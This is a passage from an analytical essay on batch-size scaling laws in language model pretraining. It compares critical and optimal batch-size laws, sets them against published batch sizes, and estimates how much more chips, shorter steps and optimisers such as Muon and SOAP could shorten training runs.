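The plateau could also come partly from the method. Two billion tokens is only about 120 steps with a batch of 17 million tokens, and 60 with a batch twice as large. A sudden change of batch size makes the loss jump, and 60 steps may be too few for it to settle, even if the larger batch would work well over a longer stretch. Merrill and colleagues accept that a longer window might give higher estimates. Their result is good evidence that a 7-billion-parameter model can use batches of about 17 million tokens for most of its training, but weaker evidence that larger batches would fail. It also supports the common practice of starting with a small batch and increasing it during training, as OpenAI did with GPT-3 in 2020.

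### The batch size that gives the lowest loss

The optimal batch size is the one that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of data. It differs from the critical batch size, which is how large the batch can get before reaching a fixed loss takes too much extra data. A developer who cares about speed would go beyond the optimal batch size, towards the critical one.

One of the models that Bergsma and colleagues trained makes this concrete. It had 610 million parameters and learned from about 12 billion tokens. These are its final losses, with weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks the parameters, tuned for each batch size:

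| Batch size, in sequences | Final loss |
|---|---|
| 63 | 2.579 |
| 126 | 2.565 |
| 252 | 2.563 |
| 504 | 2.570 |
| 1,008 | 2.592 |
| 2,016 | 2.637 |
| 4,032 | 2.733 |
| 8,064 | 2.891 |

The best batch size here is 252 sequences. Doubling or halving it makes almost no difference, but at 8,064 sequences the model is much worse, because the same data provides only 1/32 as many training steps.

The 2018 formula can't reproduce the left-hand side of this valley, where the batch is too small. On its trade-off curve, every increase in the batch size raises the amount of data needed to reach a given loss, so a batch of one example needs the least data. This is because the formula's best learning rate for small batches is almost proportional to the batch size, so a hundred short steps on one example each reduce the loss at least as much as one long step on a hundred examples. Splitting a batch therefore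 takes more time but no extra data.

Language models trained with Adam don't behave that way. Adam sets the length of each update using running averages of recent gradients and their squares, which the formula doesn't include. Some of the penalty for small batches comes from poor settings. Zhang and colleagues found that batches below about 262,000 tokens did substantially better when Adam averaged the squared gradients over more steps, and Bergsma and colleagues found only small differences among small batches once they had tuned weight decay. But the best batch size in Bergsma's table is still well above one, as it is in several other groups' results. The formula remains useful for large batches, which are the ones that matter for an overhang.

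Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, proposed a law that covers both sides of the valley by treating the batch size and the number of steps as separate resources:

loss = L₀ + a/P^α + b/M^β + c/K^γ

P is the number of parameters, M is the batch size in tokens and K is the number of steps. The other letters are constants to be fitted. The total data D is M × K, so for a fixed amount of data, enlarging the batch reduces the third term but leaves fewer steps and increases the fourth. The best compromise is a batch proportional to D^(γ/(β+γ)). The fitted values are β = 0.139 and γ = 0.182, which makes the exponent about 0.57. In tokens, the full result is

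optimal batch size = 0.667 × D^0.566

The law also implies that each target loss requires a minimum number of steps, because a larger batch can't reduce the fourth term, and a minimum batch size, because more steps can't reduce the third. Zhou and colleagues also found a minimum batch size, as well as an optimal one, in runs with a constant learning rate, and both rose as the loss fell.

Schaipp drew the data for the main fit from about 3,000 training runs that another team had released along with its own formula, the Step Law. Those runs took nearly a million GPU hours. Schaipp kept the run with the best learning rate for each combination of model, data and batch size, then used 246 of these for fitting and 54 for checking. The models had between 59 million and 1.07 billion parameters. The resulting rule for the optimal batch size nearly matches the Step Law, and a second collection of runs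 gave a slightly steeper rule.

The law has other weaknesses. It puts L₀ at practically zero, which would mean that a good enough model could predict text perfectly. It was also not accurate enough to show how much computation a poorly chosen batch size wastes, so Schaipp fitted a separate curve to each combination of model and data. These curves were fairly flat near the best batch size, and the largest batch that wastes no more than 5% of the computation is about four times the smallest.

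### A worked example: 15 trillion tokens

Fifteen trillion tokens is a realistic amount of data for a large model. Applying the laws at that scale requires getting the units right, which the papers make needlessly hard.

Zhang and colleagues give the critical batch size as 22.91 × D^0.47, counted in sequences of 512 tokens. A caption in the paper states that D is in billions of tokens. But the paper's own forecast for 30 billion tokens is 2,833 sequences, and the formula gives 113 if D is 30 and about 2,900 if D is 30,000. So D must be in millions. With everything converted to single tokens, the law becomes

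critical batch size = 17.75 × D^0.47

For 15 trillion tokens, D^0.47 is about 1.56 million, and the critical batch size is about 28 million tokens. Bergsma and colleagues quote the original coefficient as if it already applied to tokens, which would give 36 million.

Schaipp's law gives an optimal batch of about 19 million tokens. Schaipp also lists three competing laws for the optimal batch size: the Step Law, the one from Bergsma and colleagues, and one that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2024. Here are all five at 15 trillion tokens:

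| Law | What it estimates | Formula, in tokens | At 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Critical batch size (20% extra data) | 17.75 × D^0.47 | 28 million |
| Schaipp | Optimal batch size | 0.667 × D^0.566 | 19 million |
| Step Law | Optimal batch size | 0.58 × D^0.571 | 19 million |
| Bergsma and colleagues, with 2,048-token sequences | Optimal batch size | 62.7 × D^0.383 | 7 million |
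| DeepSeek, 2024 | Optimal batch size | 0.086 × D^0.688 | 100 million |

The 28 million figure depends on the 20% threshold. The 2018 definition, which allows twice the minimum data, would put the limit at about 140 million tokens. A developer in a hurry with spare chips might well accept using that much data.

All of these numbers are extrapolations. The longest runs by Zhang and colleagues used about 25 billion tokens. 15 trillion is 600 times as many, and the predicted batch is more than three times the largest they tried. The runs behind Schaipp's law had batches of at most 4.2 million tokens. Extrapolating this far turns small differences in the exponent into large differences in the result, which is why the four estimates of the optimal batch size range from 7 million to 100 million tokens.

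Schaipp's paper shows how sensitive these estimates are to which runs are included. A simple power law fitted directly to the best batch sizes in the full collection gives an optimum of about 23 million tokens for 15 trillion training tokens. Leaving out the runs with the most data for each model size, with no other substantial change, lowers that to about 9 million. Schaipp's own law was much less sensitive to missing runs, but it and the law for the critical batch size can't both be exactly right. Its exponent is higher, so the optimal batch would overtake the critical one at around 700 trillion training tokens, which is impossible by definition.

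The laws do agree that the usable batch size grows with the amount of training data, but more slowly than the data does. For 15 trillion tokens of training data, it is probably in the tens of millions of tokens, though it could be several times larger or smaller.

### What developers actually use

Published batch sizes have risen about thirtyfold since 2020. *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules* (Li, Bu and Xu, 2026) collects them from technical reports. OpenAI's GPT-3 reached 3.2 million tokens per step in 2020, and Google's PaLM reached 4.2 million in 2022. Meta's Llama 3 405B ended at 16 million in 2024, and Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, used 67 million throughout its training in 2025. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), went up to 94.4 million. The newest report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), gives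 a constant batch of 100.6 million tokens over 45 trillion tokens of training.

For some of these models, the amount of training data is also public, so we can compare their batch sizes with what the two main laws predict. The table also includes a smaller experimental run from *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, which increased its batch size from 1 million to 25 million tokens in seven stages.

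| Model | Training tokens | Largest batch, in tokens | Critical batch size, by the law of Zhang and colleagues | Optimal batch size, by the law of Schaipp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 300 billion | 3.2 million | 4.4 million | 2.1 million |
| Gopher (2021) | 300 billion | 6 million | 4.4 million | 2.1 million |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 1.4 trillion | 3 million | 9.1 million | 5.0 million |
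| GLM-130B (2022) | 400 billion | 8.7 million | 5.0 million | 2.5 million |
| Kimi-K2 (2025) | 15.5 trillion | 67 million | 28 million | 19 million |
| Olmo-core run (2026) | 2.1 trillion | 25 million | 11 million | 6.2 million |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (2026) | 45 trillion | 101 million | 46 million | 36 million |

Some of the older models were trained with batches below the critical batch size, and others with batches above it. The three recent models all used batches 2.2 to 2.4 times the critical size. Training data grew 150-fold from GPT-3 to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Under the D^0.47 law, the batch size should have grown about tenfold, but it grew 31-fold.

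One possible explanation is that developers knowingly exceed the 20% limit. On the trade-off curve, a batch 2.4 times that limit needs about 48% more data than the minimum. That is expensive, but a larger batch shortens the run and often uses the hardware more efficiently, so a company with a deadline could find it worthwhile.

Alternatively, the laws may set the limit too low for current models. The experiments behind them used dense models, in which every parameter processes every token. The three recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only a few experts for each token. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) points out that with 8 of 256 experts active, each expert receives about 3% of the batch on average. A batch of 100 million tokens would then give each expert about 3 million, roughly the batch size GPT-3 used for the whole model. The Olmo-core run used 4 of 48 experts per token,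 so each expert received about 2 million tokens of the full batch. Experts often hold more than 90% of a model's parameters, so most of the network trains with a much smaller batch than the full one. The remaining parameters still process the whole batch and may limit its size.

A newer optimiser may have helped Kimi-K2, but it can't explain the Olmo-core run, which used a version of Adam. I expect both explanations are partly true, but we can't separate them using the published batch sizes. A successful run with a batch of 100 million tokens shows that training works at that size. To find out how much data the large batch wasted, someone would have to train the same model again with a smaller batch, which is rarely affordable at this scale.

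The most capable models are missing from this comparison. The collection by Li and colleagues has no OpenAI model after GPT-3, no Google model after PaLM and no Anthropic model, and the leading laboratories don't publish their batch sizes. Even some developers of open-weight models keep them private. In its Qwen3 report, Alibaba says it used scaling laws to choose the batch size but doesn't give the number. The companies most likely to build a human-level system may therefore know much better than outsiders how many chips a single training run can use.

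## How much sooner would a model arrive with ten or a hundred times more chips?

The critical batch size limits how far extra chips can reduce the number of steps in a run. The time per step depends mostly on how fast chips can exchange partial results, and it can probably fall further.

The hypothetical run from earlier uses 3,000 chips to train a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens in 58 days. It takes a million steps, each of which lasts five seconds and processes 10 million tokens.

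### The same model, with steps of the same length

Suppose the developer uses all the extra chips for data parallelism. With a hundred times more chips, the batch is a hundred times larger and each step still takes five seconds. Assume that the 2018 trade-off curve holds, that the developer retunes the learning rate for each batch size, that combining the gradients takes no time, and that new text never runs out. The last two assumptions overstate how much extra chips help.

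Let N be the critical batch size, by the 2018 definition that allows twice the minimum data, and B the starting batch. Multiplying the chips by k then gives

speed-up = (1 + N/B) ÷ (1 + N/(kB))

If the run is already at the critical batch size, N/B is 1 and the top of the fraction is 2. With ten times the chips, the bottom falls to 1.1 and the speed-up is 1.8. The bottom can never fall below 1, so the speed-up can't exceed 2, however many chips are added. If the run starts at a tenth of the critical batch size, the top is 11. Ten times the chips then reduce the bottom to 2, and the speed-up is 5.5.

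| Starting batch, as a share of the critical batch size | Ten times the chips | A hundred times | Any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 5.5 | 10 | 11 |
| One fifth | 4 | 5.7 | 6 |
| One half | 2.5 | 2.9 | 3 |
| Equal | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |

The invented run is close to the top row. For 10 trillion tokens, the D^0.47 law gives a critical batch size of about 23 million tokens at the 20% threshold, or about 114 million by the 2018 definition. Ten times the chips would shorten the run from 58 days to about 10, and a hundred times would shorten it to between five and six days.

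Recent large models had less to gain from more chips. Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used batches 2.2 to 2.4 times the 20% threshold, or nearly half the critical batch size. By this calculation, even unlimited chips would have made those runs only about three times faster. The speedup would be larger if the law underestimates the batch-size limit for mixture-of-experts models, which is quite possible.

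Training faster this way also takes much more computation. If the hypothetical run were already at the critical batch size, with ten times the chips it would finish in 32 days but need 55 trillion tokens instead of 10 trillion. With a hundred times the chips, it would finish less than three days sooner than that and need 505 trillion tokens.

### A model with a hundred times the computation

A developer hoping for a superhuman system would probably use a hundred times the chips to train a better model with a hundred times the FLOP. As before, the compute-optimal choice is a model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 100 trillion tokens.

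If the batch grows as D^0.47, ten times the data (D) makes it about 3 times larger, so the run needs 3.4 times as many steps. It still finishes in 58 days only if each step takes 1.5 seconds instead of 5.

Data parallelism can use only part of the hundredfold increase in chips. The batch is 3 times larger, so 3 times as many copies of the model can work on it, each with as much data as before. To use the rest, model parallelism has to spread each copy over 34 times as many chips. A factor of 10 matches the growth of the model and leaves each chip with the same work per step. The remaining factor of 3.4 reduces the work per chip, which shortens the step.

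The result depends on how fast the batch can grow. The table compares four rules, where P is the number of parameters and C is the total computation.

| Growth of the batch | Batch, in tokens | Steps | Duration with five-second steps | Step time needed to finish in 58 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 million | 10 million | 580 days | 0.5 seconds |
| P^(1/3) | 22 million | 4.6 million | 270 days | 1.1 seconds |
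| D^0.47 | 30 million | 3.4 million | 196 days | 1.5 seconds |
| C^0.327 (DeepSeek, 2024) | 45 million | 2.2 million | 128 days | 2.3 seconds |

A tenfold increase in computation is much easier. Parameters and tokens each grow by a factor of 3.2, the D^0.47 rule makes the batch 1.7 times larger, and the number of steps rises by a factor of 1.8. If each step took the same time as before, the run would take about 107 days.

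The developer could also accept some waste and use larger batches than these rules give, such as 100 million tokens instead of 30 million for the larger run. Based on the trade-off curve, that run would then take about 69 days with five-second steps and use 19% more text. The penalty is this small because the hypothetical run started so far below its critical batch size. For a developer who started at half the critical batch size, the larger run would take 1.8 times as long as the original and use 80% more text. Starting at the critical batch size would raise those figures to 2.2 times and 120%.

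So even if steps can't get any shorter, the batch limit lengthens this hundredfold jump from two months to between two and slightly over four months, which is a small delay relative to the size of the jump. Finding enough text may be harder, because these runs need about 120 to 220 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash trained on 45 trillion.

### The shortest possible run

The serial work inside a training step limits how far engineers can shorten it. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated the minimum length of a step in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (2024). A chip needs some time to start a multiplication and pass on the result, however small the multiplication is. They measured a minimum of about 4.5 microseconds on NVIDIA's A100 chip, and assumed 9 microseconds in total because messages between chips also take microseconds.

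Their simplified network does two multiplications per layer, one after the other. It does them on the way forward, to compute the loss, and again on the way back, to compute the gradient. If L is the number of layers and t is the 9-microsecond delay, then

shortest step = 4 × L × t

Compute-optimal training uses about 20 tokens per parameter, so a model with P parameters and a batch of B tokens needs 20P/B steps. Multiplying the two gives

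shortest run = 80 × P × L × t / B

The number of chips doesn't appear in this formula. With 100 layers and a batch of 4 million tokens, the largest model that can be trained in three months has about 430 trillion parameters and takes about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph stress that the estimate of this limit, called the latency wall, is rough because the largest possible computation depends on the square of most of the inputs. Doubling the batch size or halving the number of layers quadruples it.

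The same formula gives the minimum duration of a more realistic run, in which a model with 1 trillion parameters trains on 20 trillion tokens in batches of 4 million. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a plainer account of the same work, which Erdil did there, uses 120 layers, which makes the shortest step 4.3 milliseconds. The run has 5 million steps, so it takes at least 6 hours. With 100 layers the minimum is 5 hours.

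The run needs 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. To do that much arithmetic in 6 hours, a developer would need about 14 million chips, each running at 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. About 39,000 such chips would finish it in three months.

A batch of 4 million tokens is also small for so much data. The D^0.47 law allows a batch of about 32 million tokens, which would lower the minimum time to under an hour and raise the number of chips to about 110 million. Latency is therefore far from the main obstacle for models of this size.

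### Why efficiency fails first

Even 14 million chips couldn't finish in 6 hours. That chip count assumes every chip calculates at full speed the whole time, but the 9 microseconds are overhead. A run can approach the 6-hour minimum only as the time spent on arithmetic approaches zero, which would require many more chips, nearly all of them idle at any moment.

Moving data slows the chips down well before that. To multiply two square tables of d by d numbers, a chip does about 2d³ operations but reads and writes only about 3d² numbers. Halving d cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data only to a quarter, so when the work is split into small enough pieces, the chip spends most of its time fetching numbers. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that on an H100, the successor to the A100, this starts to happen when the tables are smaller than about 900 by 900, for 8-bit numbers.

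Communication between chips also limits the speedup. In data parallelism, the copies of the model must exchange a full set of gradients at every step, however little data each copy has processed. As steps get shorter, this exchange takes up a larger share of each step.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a simulator that searches for the fastest way to combine different kinds of parallelism on a given cluster. They counted a run as inefficient once its chips delivered less than 80% of what one chip can sustain alone. Three-month runs of dense models on H100s became inefficient at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a thousandth of the latency wall. The threshold was slightly higher for the older A100, at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, because arithmetic improved more than memory and network between the A100 and the H100.

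This limit also implies a minimum time for an efficient training step. The paper's simpler closed-form calculation gives the same limit for H100s, assuming a fixed batch of 4 million tokens and a depth of 100 layers. A compute-optimal model trained with 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP has about 13 trillion parameters and needs about 65 million steps. Fitting them into three months leaves 0.12 seconds for each. That is around thirty times the absolute minimum, but only a twelfth of the 1.5 seconds that the hundredfold jump requires.

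By this estimate, model parallelism could easily supply the missing factor of 3.4. It could also speed up a run whose batch can't grow any further. Training the 1-trillion-parameter model in three months on 39,000 chips takes about 1.6 seconds per step. With ten times the chips and the same batch, each step would take 0.16 seconds and the run would finish in nine days.

A hundred times the chips would go past the efficient range. Once data movement is the bottleneck, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect output per chip to fall roughly with the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, so a further tenfold increase in chips makes training only about five times faster. On that basis, a hundred times the chips would finish the run in a little under two days, about twice as long as with perfect scaling.

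The twofold limit from the trade-off curve therefore applies only to data parallelism, and a developer whose engineers can also shorten the steps may go far beyond it. But the simulation ignores chip failures and assumes that chips can do most of their communication while they calculate, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect real runs to fall short of it.

### How batch growth moves the limits

The simulation already increases the batch size in proportion to P^(1/3), following the older idea that the critical batch size rises as the loss falls. Larger models also tend to have more layers, roughly in proportion to P^0.27, which adds serial work. The two effects nearly cancel, so the simpler calculation can hold batch size and the number of layers fixed.

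If the batch grows faster than the number of layers, the limits are much higher. When Epoch AI put the D^0.47 law into the model, the efficiency limit rose from 2 × 10²⁸ to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. With DeepSeek's 2024 law, it rose to 3 × 10³³ FLOP. In the most optimistic case, the latency wall moved to 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP, though a run of that size would use more energy than the world consumes in a year.

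Better hardware would help less. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modeled a hypothetical cluster in which every H100 had the fast links normally found only inside a server and all delays were ten times shorter. The efficiency limit rose to 5 × 10³¹ FLOP. Either change alone raised it much less.

Money would probably run out before any of these limits mattered. At September 2024 rental prices, a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost more than a trillion dollars.

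### What real clusters achieve

MLPerf Training, a benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons, measures how long a cluster takes to train a model to a set accuracy. This is a better test of how much extra chips shorten training than tokens processed per second, because an oversized batch can raise that rate while also raising the number of tokens needed to reach the same accuracy.

With moderate numbers of chips, training speeds up almost in proportion to the number used. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, reports results from November 2026 for DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. Going from 256 to 1,024 of NVIDIA's newest chips cut the training time from 16 minutes to about four, which is about 97% of a perfect fourfold speedup.

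The gains shrink in larger clusters. MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026) collects companies' descriptions of their own results from June. The cloud company CoreWeave trained the same model on three sizes of cluster, using NVIDIA's previous generation of chips:

| Chips | Minutes | Speed-up from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 5.54 | |
| 4,096 | 3.09 | 1.8 |
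| 8,192 | 2.02 | 1.5 |

Four times the chips made training only 2.7 times faster, though CoreWeave calls this "near-linear". If training time consists of a fixed part plus a part that shrinks in proportion to the number of chips, the last two results put the fixed part at just under a minute. Unlimited chips could then only about double the speed of the largest cluster. Three measurements are weak evidence for that estimate, and they can't separate the effect of larger batches from that of slower communication.

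Comparing the two rounds gives a similar result. NVIDIA (2026) reports 8.03 minutes for DeepSeek-V3 on 1,024 chips of the same generation as CoreWeave's. Between this run and CoreWeave's fastest, eight times as many chips gave four times the speed, though the software also changed from one round to the next. The largest clusters in the November round had 10,240 chips.

For Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, NVIDIA reported a time of 10 minutes on 5,120 chips in November 2025. By June 2026, NVIDIA's table of records listed a best time of 7.07 minutes on 8,192 chips. The later run was 1.4 times as fast with 1.6 times as many chips, though the software had again changed somewhat.

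One result in the MLCommons collection shows how much an oversized batch can slow training. The computer maker HPE trained the Llama model on a single rack in 475 minutes. Shortening the warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises gradually, cut this to 158 minutes. Reducing the batch size as well cut it to 50. A small cluster can't use the extra parallelism of a large batch, so the extra tokens that batch requires only lengthen training. If the smaller batch accounts for all of the last improvement, the trade-off curve implies that the original batch was more than twice the critical size.

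These times cover only part of a training run. According to MLCommons, the Llama 405B benchmark starts from a checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained model. AMD, a rival chipmaker, says its text benchmark covers an early part of training. The critical batch size is lowest early in training, so such a benchmark probably reaches the batch limit sooner than a full run. A full run also has problems that a two-minute test avoids, such as chips failing partway through.

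### Why small groups of chips force large batches

The best ways to shorten a step need very fast links between chips. When engineers split the multiplications inside a layer across several chips, the chips have to exchange results after almost every multiplication. Engineers therefore do this only within a group of closely connected chips, usually eight in an H100 server and up to 72 in the newer racks.

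Microsoft's record Llama run follows this pattern. *Azure Sets a New Performance Record for LLM Training Benchmark* (azinheidarshenas, 2026) describes how engineers kept within racks the communication that each layer must wait for. The slower network between racks mainly combined the gradients, which chips can do while still calculating. It added only about 20 milliseconds to a 1.27-second step. That step is already shorter than the 1.5 seconds that the hundredfold jump requires, although the invented model is more than twice as large.

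Microsoft also compared clusters of 112 and 128 racks and found almost identical step times. But the engineers kept the work per chip constant, so the larger cluster must have used a larger batch, processing more data in each step. Near-perfect efficiency of this kind doesn't mean that the model learns proportionally faster.

If a copy of the model can't usefully spread over more chips, extra chips have to hold extra copies, and every copy needs data. Engineers can enlarge a copy by putting successive layers in different groups, but then each group waits for the one before it. To keep them all busy, they feed the batch through in small pieces. With S groups in the chain, even the best schedule that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph considered needs at least 2S − 1 pieces. Doubling the length of the chain halves the number of copies but roughly doubles the number of pieces each copy needs, so the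 batch stays about the same size:

smallest efficient batch ≈ 2 × (number of chips ÷ chips per group) × tokens per piece

Suppose a training run on 15 trillion tokens uses 102,400 chips, and each piece is one passage of 8,192 tokens. With the chips in groups of 8, the smallest efficient batch is about 210 million tokens, and on the trade-off curve the run would use two and a half times the minimum data. With groups of 64, the smallest efficient batch is about 26 million tokens, just under this run's 20% threshold of 28 million.

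Engineers can reduce this problem by splitting long passages across chips, placing experts on different servers or leaving some chips idle, but these methods all reduce efficiency when the links are slow. A large stock of older chips in small groups is therefore less useful for a single training run than its total computing power suggests, though it could still run many separate copies of a finished model. The same pressure may help explain why published batch sizes have grown faster than the D^0.47 law predicts.

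### How long frontier training takes now

Real training runs last far longer than any of these minimums. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on around 16,000 chips for about two months in 2024. Based on estimates for 38 models, Epoch AI finds that training time for frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 each year since 2020. It expects the trend to reach a practical ceiling of about nine months around May 2027. Counting back from that date at the same growth rate gives training times of a little over five months for the end of 2025 and about seven and a half for the end of 2026. These figures are based on the trend rather than on records of individual runs, and Epoch AI says in its article on data movement that runs rarely exceed six months in practice.

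The ceiling on training time is economic, because a developer who trains for too long would have done better to wait and start later with better chips and algorithms. *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* argues that two of this economic model's assumptions are false and that past runs don't support its account of how researchers choose the length of a run, although nearly all the model's upper bounds are consistent with those runs.

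The largest known training run in late 2024 used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Epoch AI estimated that the compute used in the largest runs was growing by a factor of four to five each year. At that rate, the largest runs would have reached roughly 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP by late 2025 and 10²⁷ by late 2026. Even the 2026 figure is only about a twentieth of the efficiency limit for a three-month run.

A run of 10²⁷ FLOP that lasts seven and a half months needs about 130,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. If each step took 0.12 seconds, with the same small batch of 4 million tokens, the run would take about 20 days and need about 1.4 million chips. Real clusters may achieve only part of that speed-up. But the length of today's runs seems to depend mainly on how many chips a developer can get or will commit to one model, so a sudden tenfold increase in supply could shorten them considerably.

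## Can better training methods raise the limit?

The critical batch size depends on the training method as well as the task. In the bowl-shaped loss described earlier, the steepest direction caps the learning rate, so the flattest direction needs hundreds of steps even without noise. A method that takes longer steps along flat directions would need far fewer steps on the same model and data. Momentum has a milder effect of this kind, and it extended perfect scaling sixteenfold for a small image classifier. If a new method could do something similar for large language models, a single training run could use more chips than it can now.

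### Growing the batch during training

The critical batch size rises during training, so a batch size that suits the end of a run wastes data at the beginning. Batch-size warm-up avoids this by starting with a small batch and enlarging it during the run.

Merrill and colleagues used their measurements of OLMo 1B to plan such a schedule. They started with a batch of 4.2 million tokens and doubled it after 168 billion tokens and again after 503 billion. For comparison, they trained the model with two constant batch sizes. Each run used 608 billion tokens, then another 50 billion while the learning rate fell to zero.

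| Batch size, in tokens | Training steps saved | Loss after 608 billion tokens | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 million throughout | 0% | 2.6057 | 2.5486 |
| 4.2 million, rising to 16.8 million | 43% | 2.5891 | 2.5433 |
| 16.8 million throughout | 75% | 2.5962 | 2.5506 |

Taking 43% fewer steps makes training about 1.8 times as fast if every step takes the same time. The three final losses are so close that chance could explain their order. The small constant batch did slightly better than the other two on question-answering tasks. A developer in a hurry might prefer the large constant batch, which took a quarter as many steps as the small one and ended with a loss only 0.002 higher.

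Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Catch-Up, Late Switching*, explain why large batches add so little early in training. They trained language models with up to 1.1 billion parameters on up to 1 trillion tokens. When a run switched from a small batch to a large one, its loss soon matched that of a run that had used the large batch for the same number of steps. In their theory, this happens because the model quickly "forgets" the noise from the small batches. For hard tasks with a fixed amount of data, they recommend keeping the batch small for most of training and switching late.

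For a given amount of data, that schedule takes more steps than switching early. Compared with a constant large batch, it reaches the same loss in about the same number of steps with less data. Warm-up therefore reduces the data a fast run needs but doesn't lower the minimum number of steps.

### Optimisers that use curvature

AdamW, the version of Adam with weight decay, adjusts each parameter separately, dividing its average gradient by the gradient's typical size. Muon, a newer optimiser, instead treats each layer's parameters as a table, or matrix, and adjusts patterns that run across the whole table.

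Suppose a layer has four parameters in a two-by-two table, and the average gradient is

| | |
|---|---|
| 50.5 | 49.5 |
| 49.5 | 50.5 |

This gradient combines two patterns. In the first, with strength 100, all four parameters move together. In the second, with strength 1, the two on the diagonal move one way and the other two move the opposite way. If the gradient stays steady, AdamW turns every entry into 1, which leaves only the strong pattern. Muon gives both patterns equal strength, which produces ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its update also makes progress along the weak pattern.

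Muon does this approximately with a short series of matrix multiplications. SOAP, a related optimiser, estimates the patterns over many steps and applies Adam to them, which takes more memory.

Essential AI compared Muon with AdamW in *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025), using models with up to 4 billion parameters and batches of up to 16 million tokens. AdamW needed more data to reach the same loss, and the ratio of AdamW's data to Muon's didn't shrink as the batch grew. For one target loss, AdamW needed about 2 billion more tokens than Muon whether the model had 1, 2 or 4 billion parameters.

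A constant ratio doesn't mean that Muon has a higher critical batch size. If AdamW needed 30% more data at every batch size, both optimisers would reach diminishing returns at the same point, and Muon would take fewer steps. The evidence on the largest batches is mixed. In *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025), Muon's advantage on a 320-million-parameter language model narrowed at the largest batch sizes.

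NVIDIA's larger experiments were more favourable. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* describes training a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens. With Muon and batches that grew to 75 million tokens, the model scored 74.0 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and averaged 81.5 in mathematics and 61.9 in coding. With AdamW and batches of 25 million tokens, it scored 73.4, 79.7 and 62.2. Muon thus matched AdamW with little more than a third as many steps, although warm-up, which only the large-batch runs used, may explain part of this result. The paper also reports that Muon and SOAP worked well with batches of up to 100 million tokens, while AdamW got worse as batches grew.

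They used a rule to transfer learning rates between batch sizes, which may have put AdamW at a disadvantage. Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026) tested more than 200 such rules for Muon in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, and none worked best in every case. They then tuned five optimisers separately at each of four batch sizes, training a small language model on 1.7 billion tokens. SOAP was best up to 1 million tokens per batch. At 2 million, Shampoo, the older method from which SOAP developed, came first and SOAP came third.

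They explain the reversal with a simple model of curvature and noise. Correcting for curvature means taking longer steps in flat directions, which also amplifies the noise there. A large batch has less noise to amplify, so a stronger correction helps. Tests at today's batch sizes could therefore miss the optimisers that would benefit most from a sudden supply of chips.

Dang and colleagues also traced much of the harm from large batches to a tiny fraction of directions. Starting from saved copies of a run with batches of 128,000 tokens, they raised the batch to 2 million but kept making small-batch updates in the 768 steepest of about 85 million directions. For most of training, this removed between 35% and 59.5% of the extra loss that the larger batch caused over the next 8% of the run. Using 768 random directions instead changed the extra loss by at most 3%. So a method that handled the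 steepest directions separately might tolerate much larger batches. The experiment didn't save time, because it still computed 16 small updates in sequence for every large one.

### How far could the number of steps fall?

Muon and SOAP use rough estimates of curvature that take little compute. Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025) tested how much a nearly exact correction for curvature would help in *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*. Their Gauss-Newton method approximates the loss around the current parameters by a bowl and moves towards the bottom. If the loss really were a bowl, one step would reach the bottom, even if the bowl were a thousand times steeper in some directions than in others. Real losses have more complicated shapes, so the method has to build a new bowl after every step.

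They trained models with 150 million parameters, using batches so large that enlarging them further would save almost no steps. These are the steps each method needed to reach the same loss, after a short initial phase with AdamW:

| Method | Steps |
|---|---|
| Muon | about 860 |
| SOAP | 292 |
| Gauss-Newton, each layer separately | 78 |
| Full Gauss-Newton | 54 |

The layer-by-layer result is encouraging because practical optimisers also treat layers separately. Gauss-Newton benefited from larger batches too. In a related test with a slightly easier target, it was still improving at 40 million tokens per batch, while AdamW's gains levelled off at about 4 million and Muon's and SOAP's at about 12 million.

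However, each of these 54 steps contains many smaller steps that must run one after another. The full curvature table for such a model would have more than 10¹⁶ entries, so Abreu and colleagues never built it. Instead, they minimized the approximate loss at each step by running Muon on a sequence of small batches of about 131,000 tokens. Each Gauss-Newton step used 240 million tokens, so it contained about 1,800 Muon steps, for a total of roughly 100,000.

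The experiment shows that better curvature information is valuable, but not how to get it quickly. Abreu and colleagues present their method as a tool for analysis and say their implementation is about 1.5 times slower than standard training. A practical version would have to find the bottom of each bowl with much less serial work, and nobody has shown that such a version would work on a large model.

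### Synchronising less often

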